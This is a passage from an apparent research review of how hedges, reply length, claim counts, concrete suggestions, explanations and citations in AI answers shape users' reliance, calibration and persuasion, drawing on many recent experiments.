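Wu and colleagues can't say whether any of this influence was welcome, because their AI's factual answers were always right. For that we need selectivity. If wording is the only clue users have, a little algebra shows what it depends on:

selectivity = (a − b) × (w − r)

Here a is the share of unhedged answers that users follow, b is the share of hedged answers that they follow, w is the share of wrong answers that are hedged, and r is the share of right answers that are hedged. The first bracket measures how much users heed hedges, and the second measures how well hedges distinguish wrong answers from right ones.

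Suppose users follow 90% of unhedged answers and 10% of hedged ones, roughly as in the trivia game. If a model hedges 80% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones, users follow 74% of the right answers and 26% of the wrong ones, a selectivity of 48 points. If it hedges everything, nothing, or a random half of its answers, it hedges right and wrong answers equally often and selectivity is zero. Hedging everything does reduce overreliance, but it makes users reject right answers as often as wrong ones.

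Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested the effect of well-placed and badly placed hedges. They used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and an AI, GPT-4.1, picks one and places it on a board that the person can't see. The AI chose the wrong piece about two times in three. The researchers showed 210 people these moments from the human player's side and asked whether they would accept the move.

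| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 points |
| Message plus a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 points |
| Description, with hedges on about half the wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 points |
| Description, with hedges wherever the AI's own uncertainty was high | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 points |

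People given the original messages, which were often vague, couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones at all. Precise descriptions helped because people could compare them with what they had asked for. Adding hedges to the messages about wrong moves helped further, but the researchers could do this only because they already knew which moves were wrong.

The last row shows the kind of hedging a developer could have done with this model. The researchers asked the model to spread its confidence over the available pieces and added a hedge when the spread was wide. That signal was barely better than chance at identifying errors. If the hedges were merely useless, selectivity should have stayed near the 21.5 points achieved with descriptions alone, but it was only half that. Perhaps people deferred to the hedge instead of checking the description. Each group had only about 42 people, so some of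 the drop may be due to chance.

The medical experiment seems to be an exception to the rule, because accuracy rose even though the hedges were random. Kim and colleagues reported accuracy separately for the AI's right and wrong answers, so we can calculate selectivity. Without hedges, people ended up agreeing with 88.5% of the AI's right answers and 67.0% of its wrong ones, a selectivity of 21.5 points. In the "I'm not sure" group, selectivity was 35.8 points for unhedged answers and 41.2 for hedged ones.

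Those participants could also check the answers, which the formula doesn't account for. In the first-person group, 34% said they had done their own internet search when the answer was hedged, compared with 23% when it wasn't. The hedges didn't identify the wrong answers, but they led more people to sources that could. People without the AI reached the answers it would have given on 77.9% of the questions it got right and 35.3% of those it got wrong, a difference of 42.6 points. The hedges therefore seem to have brought people back to roughly the result they would have got with a search engine alone. This is an exploratory result from eight questions, but it suggests that even badly placed hedges can be useful when the answer is easy to check, as with the employee's notice period, but not with whether she'll regret resigning.

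### Whether hedges become boilerplate

A common objection is that users will stop noticing hedges if every reply contains one. The first bracket in the formula would then shrink towards zero, and even perfectly placed hedges would have almost no effect.

Research on warnings supports the worry. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of a browser extension that warns chatbot users about risks, cites evidence that people pay less and less attention to repeated security warnings. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a personal dilemma with a chatbot. For one group, a banner above the chat stated throughout that this was an AI, but it made no detectable difference to how they perceived the chatbot. The banner presumably told them something they already knew, whereas a hedge on one particular answer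 could be more informative.

People also hedge for reasons other than doubt. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) points out that they do it to be polite, especially to someone of higher status, and to protect their credibility in case they are wrong. A user who takes a model's hedge as politeness will ignore it. A few participants in the medical experiment interpreted the hedges as an attempt to avoid liability or appear thoughtful. The Japanese results also fit the objection, since participants were more willing to rely on hedged answers in a language where hedges are common. But languages differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence that the frequency of hedges was the cause.

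The best evidence against the objection comes from a longer version of the trivia game. Zhou and colleagues had people play 50 rounds and told them after each one how they had done. When the AI was emphatic only on right answers and hedged only on wrong ones, people's reliance on hedged answers fell from 7% in the early rounds to about 1% after 20 rounds, and their reliance on emphatic answers rose from 94% to 99%. The hedges affected people more over time because they reliably marked wrong answers. These figures are somewhat inflated, though, because the researchers dropped the worst-performing fifth of participants to remove people who weren't trying.

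The researchers also tested misleading wording. One group saw five emphatic wrong answers during the first 20 rounds and made good decisions 76% of the time. Afterwards the wording was reliable again, but their score recovered only to 86%. Another group, which saw five hedged right answers instead, did worse at first, at 66%, but recovered to 98%. In this game, early overconfidence harmed later decisions more than early underconfidence did. It also made people slightly more likely to rely on hedged answers.

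Most users of a chat assistant don't get that kind of feedback. If the employee follows the advice, she will learn how long her job search takes only months later, and by then she may have forgotten how the model worded its answer. Under those conditions, users can hardly learn how well a model's hedges match its accuracy, so habituation is a more serious risk in ordinary use than in the game.

The form of the uncertainty cue also matters. According to *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking individual uncertain words in a reply made people agree with the AI more but didn't make them better at detecting its errors. Marking uncertain relations between parts of the reply led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches. They may have taken the marks to mean that someone had already checked the reply, which is the opposite of what happened in the medical experiment.

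### How well current models express uncertainty

The second bracket in the formula depends on the model, and models have improved on it since 2023. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that when newer models judge texts, their verdicts agree better with the confidence they state. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that larger models generally state better-calibrated confidence than smaller ones from the same generation, and that more reasoning before answering also tends to help. But newer models are not always better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, recent model, was by far the worst in that comparison.

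Calibration varies with the task as well as the model. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested in June were overconfident, by up to 29 points. In July, the average confidence of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was within 0.1 points of its accuracy. But *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that when the same model answered questions, it stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on that test, but became mildly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried. A developer who checks a model's calibration on one kind of question therefore learns little about how well calibrated its medical or career advice is.

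An overconfident model can still be useful if it is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling, and estimate its chance on each. Its estimates were far too high overall, but tended to be higher for the problems it did settle. For selectivity, this ordering matters more than the numbers, because a developer could correct for general overconfidence by requiring higher confidence before the model answers without hedging. That would not help if the model's confidence were unrelated to its accuracy.

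All these figures come from asking models how sure they are, which few users do. In ordinary replies, models often don't mention their uncertainty. Poelitz and colleagues replayed the puzzle instructions to GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and found generic hedges in fewer than 1% of cases for each model. Many of the instructions were ambiguous, but the models asked a clarifying question in only 3.5%, 16.7% and 6.2% of cases respectively. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews earlier work that similarly concluded that models tend to favour sounding helpful and decisive over expressing doubt.

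Post-training may be why models tend to write plain statements. Zhou and colleagues examined a reward model, a program that scores candidate replies during training in place of human raters. On questions about capital cities, it gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The people whose ratings were used to train it marked down hedged replies but didn't favour emphatic ones. A model trained on such scores would learn to write plain statements, which users in both the trivia game and the belief experiment readily followed.

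Post-training has mixed effects on calibration. In the open models that Terranova and colleagues tested, training to follow instructions made the internal probabilities less well calibrated but improved the calibration of the stated numbers and the wording.

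## Length, detail and concrete steps

The human ratings used in post-training favour long answers as well as plain ones. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that people prefer detailed and generally longer explanations, and suggests that models trained on such preferences may learn to write explanations that are more convincing than they should be. An employee who asks whether to resign is therefore likely to get several paragraphs when one sentence might be enough.

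A long reply contains more words than a short one, but it usually also contains more factual claims and more suggestions, and its suggestions may be more concrete. These four properties tend to rise together, though a developer could change each of them separately. Suppose the basic advice is "Look for another job before you resign." Each version below mainly increases one property:

| What increases | Advice | Words | Claims | Suggestions |
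|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | "This is a big decision, and I can see why it's on your mind. All things considered, I think it would be best to look for another job before you resign." | 31 | 0 | 1 |
| Claims | "Look for another job before you resign. Job searches in your field take about three months, and your savings will last two." | 22 | 2 | 1 |
| Suggestions | "Look for another job before you resign. Update your CV, call some former colleagues and spend less." | 17 | 0 | 4 |
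| Concreteness | "Apply for two jobs by Friday, before you resign." | 9 | 0 | 1 |

A concrete suggestion names an action, an amount or a time, so the user knows what to do next and can tell whether she has done it. In one example, making a seven-word piece of advice concrete added only two words. Adding claims and suggestions makes a response longer, so it is hard to test their effect separately from that of length.

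Researchers have measures for two of these properties. Despite its name, claim density is the total number of checkable factual claims a model makes in a conversation, not a rate per word. Advice density is the number of actionable suggestions relative to the conversation's length.

### Debaters against fast, wordy models

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compared how well AI models and people change opinions on UK policies. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political. The AI persuaders had instructions to persuade with information, and the human persuaders competed for cash prizes.

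| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 survey workers | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | The issues a week in advance | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8 hours of paid research on issues they chose | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
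| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | 8 more hours, practising against the AI | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The last lead comes from the coached debaters' own round, while the others pool several rounds. Measured the same way, the AI's lead over the uncoached debaters was 6.0 points. The coaching tool let debaters talk to the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted opinion, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Coaching narrowed the gap, but the debaters' own improvement of 1.0 point could have been due to chance.

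The debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds over each one, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. The researchers therefore added an AI limited to human message length and speed in the coached debaters' round. It averaged 55 words per message and 92 seconds between messages. This AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted one (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 5.5) and tied with the coached debaters.

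Because the researchers assigned participants at random, the restriction must have caused the drop. But it made replies both shorter and slower. Waiting a minute and a half for every reply may have bored people or given them time to think of objections. The researchers suggest that long, rapid messages may leave people less opportunity to evaluate claims and argue back. Developers of chat assistants are unlikely to slow replies that much, so it would be more useful to compare long and short replies that both arrive immediately. We can't tell from this experiment how much of the 4.2 points would remain in that comparison.

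In that round, the unrestricted AI moved opinion by roughly 14 points. The restricted AI had about 70% of that effect with less than a fifth of the words per message.

### Whether the number of claims explains the difference

The researchers think the AI's lead came more from the information it gave than from its wordiness. They used an automated system to extract the factual claims from the persuaders' messages and check them by web search. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the restricted AI about 12. As this explanation predicts, restricting the AI lowered participants' ratings most for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned, both by about 12 points out of 100. Their ratings for enjoyment and for feeling understood fell by about half as much, and they found the restricted AI more human.

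The researchers then compared thirteen groups of persuaders, human and AI. Claim density accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were (R² = 0.89). When they included both words and claims in the same analysis, claims were more strongly associated with persuasion.

The fit is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling of the number of claims is associated with the same gain, whether from 10 to 20 or from 20 to 40. If the number of claims explained the whole 4.2-point drop between 37 claims and 12, each doubling would add about 2.6 points.

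The total number of claims a model makes seems to matter more than the number per word. Both versions of the AI sent about six and a half messages per conversation, totaling roughly 1,900 words for the unrestricted version and 350 for the restricted one. The unrestricted version was more persuasive, even though it made about 1.9 claims per 100 words and the restricted version made about 3.4.

The number of claims can't fully explain the results, though. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a new average of between four and five. The restricted AI made more than twice as many and did no better. Either the debaters had some other advantage, or the delays hurt the AI enough to cancel the benefit of its extra claims. There is a similar hint in the study's own model. With the restricted AI included, people came out 1.4 points ahead of AI at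 an equal number of claims, just short of statistical significance. Apart from the restriction, the study also didn't randomly assign the differences between groups, and world-champion debaters differ from survey workers in many ways besides how many claims they make.

The accuracy of the claims mattered surprisingly little. Counting only accurate claims made the fit worse, with an R² of 0.75. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up, and false claims were as strongly associated as true ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. If the same holds for advice, adding claims would make users more likely to follow both good and bad recommendations, without making them more selective.

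The researchers offer three explanations for the link between the number of claims and persuasion. Their data can't separate these explanations, which have different consequences for a developer. Each claim may add a little persuasion. Or a long list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular user, in which case a model that first asked the employee what worried her most might be just as influential with a single fact. Or people may treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case without weighing any of them, in which case padding a reply with weak facts would also persuade them.

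### Donations, and what remained months later

Another experiment in the series measured how much people donated to Save the Children from a £1 bonus after a conversation. Some participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve. Others talked to one of 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. A control group talked to a chatbot about something unrelated. Compared with the control group, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3p and the canvassers raised it by 6.6p.

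An AI can therefore affect what people do with small sums of money as well as what they think. But this experiment had no restricted AI for comparison, so it doesn't show that length or the number of claims made the difference. The AI here told people what their own money would do, whereas the AI in the petition experiments gave information about the political issue, which changed opinions but didn't increase signing much. Facts about the consequences of an action may do more to get people to take it than general facts about the subject.

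Concrete steps are another possible explanation. In a questionnaire, participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven persuasion techniques, and the largest gap, 15 points, was for helping them plan how to act. However, the researchers caution that these ratings may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced, and the AI's higher ratings on every technique support that caution.

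In September 2026 the researchers contacted everyone again. Among those who answered, the AI's effect on policy opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversation, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

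This fading matters more when the advice takes repeated effort to follow. If a model persuades the employee to resign today, she will have resigned even if she later forgets the arguments, but she has to stay persuaded for months to follow advice to apply for two jobs every week.

### Longer explanations in ordinary questions and answers

Those models were all used to persuade people. Steyvers and colleagues tested length in a more ordinary setting, where a model answers a question and explains its answer. In the main experiment on length, 179 people each saw 40 answers to exam or trivia questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Each answer came with a long explanation, a short explanation or none, and the researchers balanced these versions across questions so that length didn't depend on difficulty. The median length was 64 to 115 words for long replies, depending on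 the model, 24 to 34 for short ones and 9 for replies without an explanation.

People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and more confident still when the explanations were long. The results were 25 times more probable if long and short explanations differed in their effect than if they didn't (a Bayes factor of 25). The Bayes factor for a difference between short explanations and none was over 100.

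The extra text didn't help people spot mistakes. Discrimination was 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, a difference that could easily be chance. Both are barely better than the 50% that random ratings would score. The models' internal probabilities scored about 75% to 78%, so the explanations didn't convey information that the models had.

This is good evidence that longer explanations raise confidence, but the models tested (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o) are now old, and participants rated answers without having to act on them outside the experiment. The long explanations also contained more reasoning, so we can't attribute the whole effect to length. Wu and colleagues' experiment on beliefs has the same problem, because its detailed replies also contained more facts.

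*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) made a more extreme comparison, between a single line of advice and a conversation of up to five minutes. In the study, 420 students answered reasoning questions and then received AI advice on a few of them. In the last piece of advice, the AI recommended the wrong answer to a question the student had answered correctly with great confidence. A single line naming that answer changed 17% of students' minds, while a conversation changed 42%. The conversation added words, arguments and the chance to respond to doubts, and any of these could have produced the gap.

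Longer exchanges are not necessarily more persuasive. In an earlier experiment by Jones and colleagues, each additional message was associated with slightly less success for the AI, probably because students who agree at once have little reason to send another message.

Other findings are consistent with an effect of length, though none isolates it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found conversations 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) lists the greater length and complexity of AI messages among the likely reasons AI was more persuasive than paid humans. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites earlier work in which prompts for different persuasive styles produced text of very different lengths, and limiting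 length could make a model less persuasive.

Smaller differences in length may not matter. In the flood-barrier study, Yazan and colleagues compared people who had received the same version of the assistant. Confidence in the experts did not change detectably more among those who happened to get longer answers, and they did not vote differently on the budget.

People may also check answers best when they are of medium length. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 24 professionals judged AI answers of 42 to 150 words to critical-thinking questions. They caught an estimated 25% of errors in short answers, 54% in medium ones and 31% in long ones. This pattern is plausible, because a very short answer gives a reader little to check and a long one may be tiring. But only seven of the fifteen answers contained errors, and each question came with an answer of only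 one length, so the errors in the medium answers may just have been easier to spot. The ranges around the three estimates also overlap.

### Telling a model to give actionable advice

People who ask about their own lives usually want to know what to do, so suggestions may matter more to them than facts. The UK trial comes closest to a randomised test of this. In their actionability prompt, Luettgau and colleagues described good advice as specific, tailored to the problem and often repeatable. They gave avoiding coffee for a few hours before bed as a good example, and "try to work less", with no indication of how, as a bad one.

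The prompt made replies about 42 words longer on average but did not detectably change how often people followed the advice. Reply length differed by an average of only half a word between people who followed the advice and those who didn't, with a plausible range of about two words either way. So the one trial that followed people into their daily lives does not support the idea that longer replies lead to more action.

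The trial is less informative about concrete steps. It varied personal details in the same way, and the estimate of their effect had a margin of error of about four percentage points. An effect of two or three points from concrete steps could easily have gone undetected. The prompt also gave the model a counsellor's role, which could have had a separate effect.

The measure of advice density is another weakness. Luettgau and colleagues used a model to label whether each chatbot message contained advice, then calculated the share that did. A message with one suggestion counted the same as a message with six. The reported figures also seem to imply that about nine in ten messages in the personal conversations contained advice, so the prompt could not raise the share much. The prompt may have led to more suggestions, or more concrete ones, without much effect on this measure.

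Conversations with participants who followed the advice had somewhat higher advice density. The trial didn't assign density at random, so users' motivation may explain the association.

A simpler reason to expect such a link is that the more suggestions a model makes, the more likely the user is to follow at least one. Suppose a user has a 30% chance of acting on any suggestion, independently of the others. If the model makes four suggestions, the chance that she acts on at least one is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. She could truthfully report following the advice much more often, even though no single suggestion was more persuasive. In practice the chances would not be independent, and a long list might put her off altogether, but simply asking users whether they followed the advice will tend to favour models that make many suggestions.

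Asking users whether they followed advice may understate the effect of concrete advice. If the model tells an employee to look for another job, she can say she followed the advice after browsing some adverts. If it tells her to apply for two jobs by Friday and she sends one application on Saturday, she may say she didn't follow it, even though she has done more. Concrete advice could therefore lead people to do more while lowering the share who say they followed it.

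Participants' ratings of how concrete the advice was did not predict whether they followed it, but the analysis adjusted for how strongly they intended to follow it. If concrete advice works by strengthening intentions, this adjustment would hide much of the effect.

### Suggestions that users can accept as they stand

Programmers usually have someone review a change before it becomes part of a program, and AI tools now write some of the review comments. Researchers can use software teams' records to see whether the programmer changed the code in response.

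*Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) found that programmers were more likely to act on concise comments with a high proportion of code to text. Depending on the tool, between 0.9% and 19.2% of valid AI comments led to changes, compared with 60% of valid human comments. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) found that the strongest predictor of whether programmers resolved an AI comment was whether it included replacement code, which multiplied the odds by 1.62. For example, if programmers resolved 40% of comments without replacement code, they would resolve about 52% of comments with it. They were also slightly more likely to resolve concise comments than wordy ones.

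Replacement code is about as concrete as advice can be, since the programmer only has to check and accept it. A chat assistant could do something similar by drafting the employee's email to a recruiter. But these are only correlations. Tools can most easily write replacement code for small, obvious faults, which programmers might have fixed however the comment was written. Programmers who read dozens of comments a day also have more reason to value brevity than someone worrying about her career.

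### Longer and more specific as causes of action

The evidence that longer advice is more persuasive is strongest for beliefs. Steyvers and colleagues randomised the length of explanations and found that longer ones made people more confident in the answer. In another experiment, restricting an AI's messages made it less persuasive. Neither experiment separated the effect of length from the effect of the added information, and the limited evidence on this suggests that the information is responsible. The evidence that length makes people act is weak. The 42 extra words in the UK trial had no detectable effect, and programmers tended to act on shorter comments.

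No published study seems to have varied how concrete a suggestion is while keeping its length and the number of suggestions the same. The petition experiments came close with a planning prompt, which increased signing by about as much as most of the other prompts did. But signing took only a few minutes, and a plan should help more with a task that people can put off.

A better test would randomly give each person either a vague or a concrete version of the same suggestion, with both versions the same length. Weeks later, the researchers would ask about an action both versions recommend, such as how many job applications the person had sent, rather than whether they had followed the advice. The researchers would also need to include some bad suggestions, because a concrete plan might make a bad idea as easy to carry out as a good one.

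## Reasons, citations and advice that defies expectations

Many of the claims that lengthen a reply are reasons. When the model tells the employee to stay in her job until she has another offer, it may add that job searches in her field take about three months and that her savings will last two. She may weigh this reason as evidence, comparing the two figures and realising that she would run out of money. Or she may take the presence of figures as a sign that the model knows what it is talking about, without comparing them.

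A good reason should make her more likely to stay whether she weighs it or only takes it as a sign of competence, so researchers need bad reasons to tell which she is doing. Suppose the model still advises her to stay but says that a job search takes one month. Her savings would outlast the search, so the reason now supports resigning. If she weighs it, it shouldn't make her more likely to stay, and it may make her doubt the advice. If she only takes it as a sign of competence, it should work as well as the good reason did. Researchers can test citations the same way, by linking to an irrelevant page. The link should reassure a user who only notices it, but not one who reads the page.

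Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, distinguish attending to an adviser's reasons from deferring to the adviser, and point out that people often do both at once. Deferring is sensible with a physicist who says there are more than four phases of matter, but riskier with a language model, which can write a fluent explanation for almost any answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, separates three qualities of an explanation: whether people find it plausible, whether it helps them decide well, and whether it reflects how the model reached its answer. A plausible explanation can fail to help people decide well and fail to reflect how the model reached its answer.

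### Explanations and sources in factual answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested explanations and sources on 308 US adults. Participants answered eight two-choice factual questions after seeing replies from a fictional model that was right half the time. Some replies gave only the answer. Others added a paragraph of explanation, three links, or both. The researchers got explanations for the wrong answers by asking ChatGPT why those answers were correct. The links led to real, relevant pages that were mostly accurate.

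| Reply | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 points |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 points |

Selectivity starts below zero because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong. The wrong answers therefore tended to sound more plausible than the right ones.

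Explanations seem to improve selectivity in the first two rows but not in the last two. Averaged over replies with and without sources, an explanation raised agreement with right answers by about 9 points and with wrong answers by about 7, a difference that could easily be chance. Participants also rated how well each reply justified its answer. Replies with an explanation but no sources averaged 5.52 out of 7 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. People evidently couldn't tell a sound explanation from an unsound one on these questions, so explanations mostly made them accept more answers.

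Sources did help people tell right answers from wrong ones. When answers came without an explanation, adding sources raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. Yet participants clicked on a link in only 26% of the cases that included links, and 189 of the 308 never clicked. When the model was wrong, those who clicked answered correctly 37% of the time and went along with the wrong answer the other 63%. Those who had links but didn't click answered correctly 24% of the time. Careful people may be more likely to click, so the links may not account for the whole difference.

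Some participants used sources only by whether they were present, as a sign of the answer's reliability. In their comments, 29 said they had gone against the model because it gave no sources. Links appeared at random in this study, so their absence was not evidence that an answer was wrong.

Whether a developer should add an explanation to a reply that already has sources depends on how often the model is right. In this experiment, the explanation raised agreement with right answers by 6.5 points and with wrong answers by 8.7, so it would improve users' answers overall if the model were right more than about 57% of the time. If people reacted the same way to a model that was right 90% of the time, they would get 74% of questions right with sources and an explanation, and 69% with sources alone. The explanation would still make them more likely to accept the model's wrong answers, which matters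 if the question is about a drug dose.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One reply stated that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which is roughly half. Participants still agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations and about 73% of those with no explanation. Some people must have been weighing what they read, and contradictions seem to have cancelled the increase in agreement that explanations otherwise produced. However, the researchers found these contradictions rather than planting them, so the three questions may have differed from the others in some other way.

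### Citations that few people check

A citation is easier to fake than an explanation, because a reader has to leave the reply to check it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some participants got answers with one or five citations. The system found these by searching the web for pages that matched the finished answer, so even the relevant ones were not the model's sources. For some participants, the researchers replaced these with links from other people's questions. The citations appeared as bracketed numbers, and participants saw the web address only if they hovered over one.

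Citations raised trust even when they were random, and five citations raised it no more than one. This fits the idea that people take a citation as a sign of competence, and participants checked the citations on fewer than 10% of the answers that had any. Relevant citations raised trust more than random ones, even though the two looked identical until someone checked. Perhaps participants who found one irrelevant link became suspicious of later answers, or the difference may be due to chance. When the researchers compared zero, one and five citations, they treated each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes differences between groups look more reliable than they are.

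People who checked a citation trusted the answer less. Average trust was 7.55 when they had checked a random citation, about the same as the 7.73 for answers with no citations. Seeing the irrelevant address may have removed the trust the citation had added, or people may have checked because they already doubted the answer. The experiment can't separate these explanations because people chose whether to check. It also measured how much people trusted the answers, not whether they relied on them.

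People do read evidence when it is close at hand. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI system's true-or-false verdicts on eight claims, each with a percentage for how certain the system was (the experiment is also a chapter of Sun's thesis). Participants could open two evidence documents within the same page. One group also saw reasons for the verdict, another saw reasons for the system's level of certainty, and a third saw only a restatement of the verdict and the percentage. Participants had five minutes to decide whether to use each verdict or do more research.

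They used 73.4% of the right verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones, a selectivity of 37.7 points. Selectivity differed by no more than three points between the three groups. The type of explanation had no detectable effect on how often people used the verdicts, how confident they were in their decisions or how much they trusted the system.

People used 62.6% of the verdicts that came with high certainty and 46.5% of those with low certainty. But the researchers had balanced certainty against correctness, so verdicts with high certainty were no more likely to be right. Like a badly placed hedge, the stated certainty changed how much people accepted but didn't help them choose what to accept.

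The evidence probably made these participants so selective, since 64% of them opened both documents for every claim. We can't be certain, because there was no group without the documents. Explanations may have discouraged reading, since about 83% of the group without explanations opened all the evidence, compared with 55% and 57% of the groups that had them. One participant's comment suggests that doubt can come before checking: "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

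### Good reasons, no reasons and absurd reasons

Landes and colleagues tested bad reasons much more directly. In one of their dilemmas, someone has promised to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds that it would sell for $300 online. In their third experiment, 663 UK adults judged a dilemma on a 100-point scale from selfish to altruistic, chatted with a chatbot, read its advice to take the selfish option, and judged the dilemma again. One group read sensible arguments for keeping the extra $100. Another read a recommendation without reasons, padded to the same length with a neutral retelling of the dilemma. The third read that laptops become sentient and feel underappreciated when sold cheaply, and that fortune-telling squirrels favour the higher price.

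The bare recommendation moved people 6.9 points towards the advice, while the absurd reasons moved them 6.9 points away from it. Sensible arguments were not detectably more persuasive than the bare recommendation, even though participants recognised that the arguments gave better reasons and raised more considerations they hadn't thought of.

That last result is less certain than it sounds. Going by the reported averages, the sensible arguments moved people by about 10 points and the bare recommendation by about 7. The margin of error on that difference is roughly four points, so good reasons could have added nothing or doubled the effect.

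Still, neither simple account fits these results well. The squirrels should have helped if people took any reason as a sign of competence, and the sensible arguments should have had a clear advantage if people weighed every reason. Landes and colleagues propose that people check whether advice seems good enough and follow it unless something looks wrong. Consistent with this, noticing that an explanation contradicted itself made people less willing to accept an answer.

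This kind of check probably catches only blatant errors, and models seldom give absurd reasons for their advice. A wrong estimate of how long a job search takes looks like a right one, so the employee would have no reason to stop and think. The finding that absurd reasons pushed people in the opposite direction also needs to be replicated, because the researchers hadn't predicted it.

People also seem to check each reply separately. In the second experiment, some of the 490 participants first got ridiculous answers from the chatbot, such as advice to deal with lazy teammates through daily interpretive dance. These participants rated the chatbot as far less trustworthy than the others did, but when it later gave sensible-sounding advice on a dilemma, the advice influenced them about as much as it influenced the others.

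*Justification optional* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2026) reports a similar result from an experiment in which 1,269 people read advice on a dilemma about sacrificing one person to save others. They were no more likely to accept the advice when it included an argument, whether they thought it came from ChatGPT or a human adviser.

Explanations raised agreement in the experiment by Kim and colleagues but had little effect here. This may be because readers of a moral dilemma already have the facts and can think of the obvious arguments themselves, whereas someone who doesn't know whether lungs contain more water than skin learns something from the explanation. Personal advice usually involves both kinds of question. The employee may need to learn how long a job search takes, but she already knows that a steady wage is useful. Length might also explain the difference, though less convincingly.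 Kim and colleagues compared a paragraph with a single sentence, while Landes and colleagues kept the length constant, but the sacrifice experiment didn't control for length and found no effect either.

### When good advice sounds wrong

If people mainly check whether advice looks wrong, they will sometimes reject good advice because it is surprising. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, tested this on 1,502 US adults, who read conversations in which a fictional patient asked about diet and cholesterol or about chest discomfort. All the advice was accurate, but only half of the participants saw advice that matched common expectations, which was to cut down on saturated fat and to go to the emergency room. The other half saw advice to eat full-fat dairy but fewer carbohydrates, and to treat the chest discomfort as acid reflux because the circumstances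 made a heart attack unlikely. Participants believed the advice came from a human nurse, a specialised "AI nurse" or ChatGPT.

| | Credibility of the advice (1 to 5) | Patient should take it (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Human nurse | 3.53 | 3.36 |
| AI nurse | 3.13 | 3.20 |
| ChatGPT | 3.21 | 3.22 |
| Expected advice | 3.46 | 3.40 |
| Surprising advice | 3.12 | 3.12 |

Surprise lowered the advice's credibility about as much as coming from an AI did. It had nearly twice as much effect as the source on ratings of whether the patient should take the advice, at 0.28 points compared with 0.14 to 0.16. Surprise did no more harm to AI advice than to the nurse's. The researchers had removed anyone who couldn't correctly name the source, but that would tend to exaggerate the source's importance, so it is unlikely to explain why surprise mattered more.

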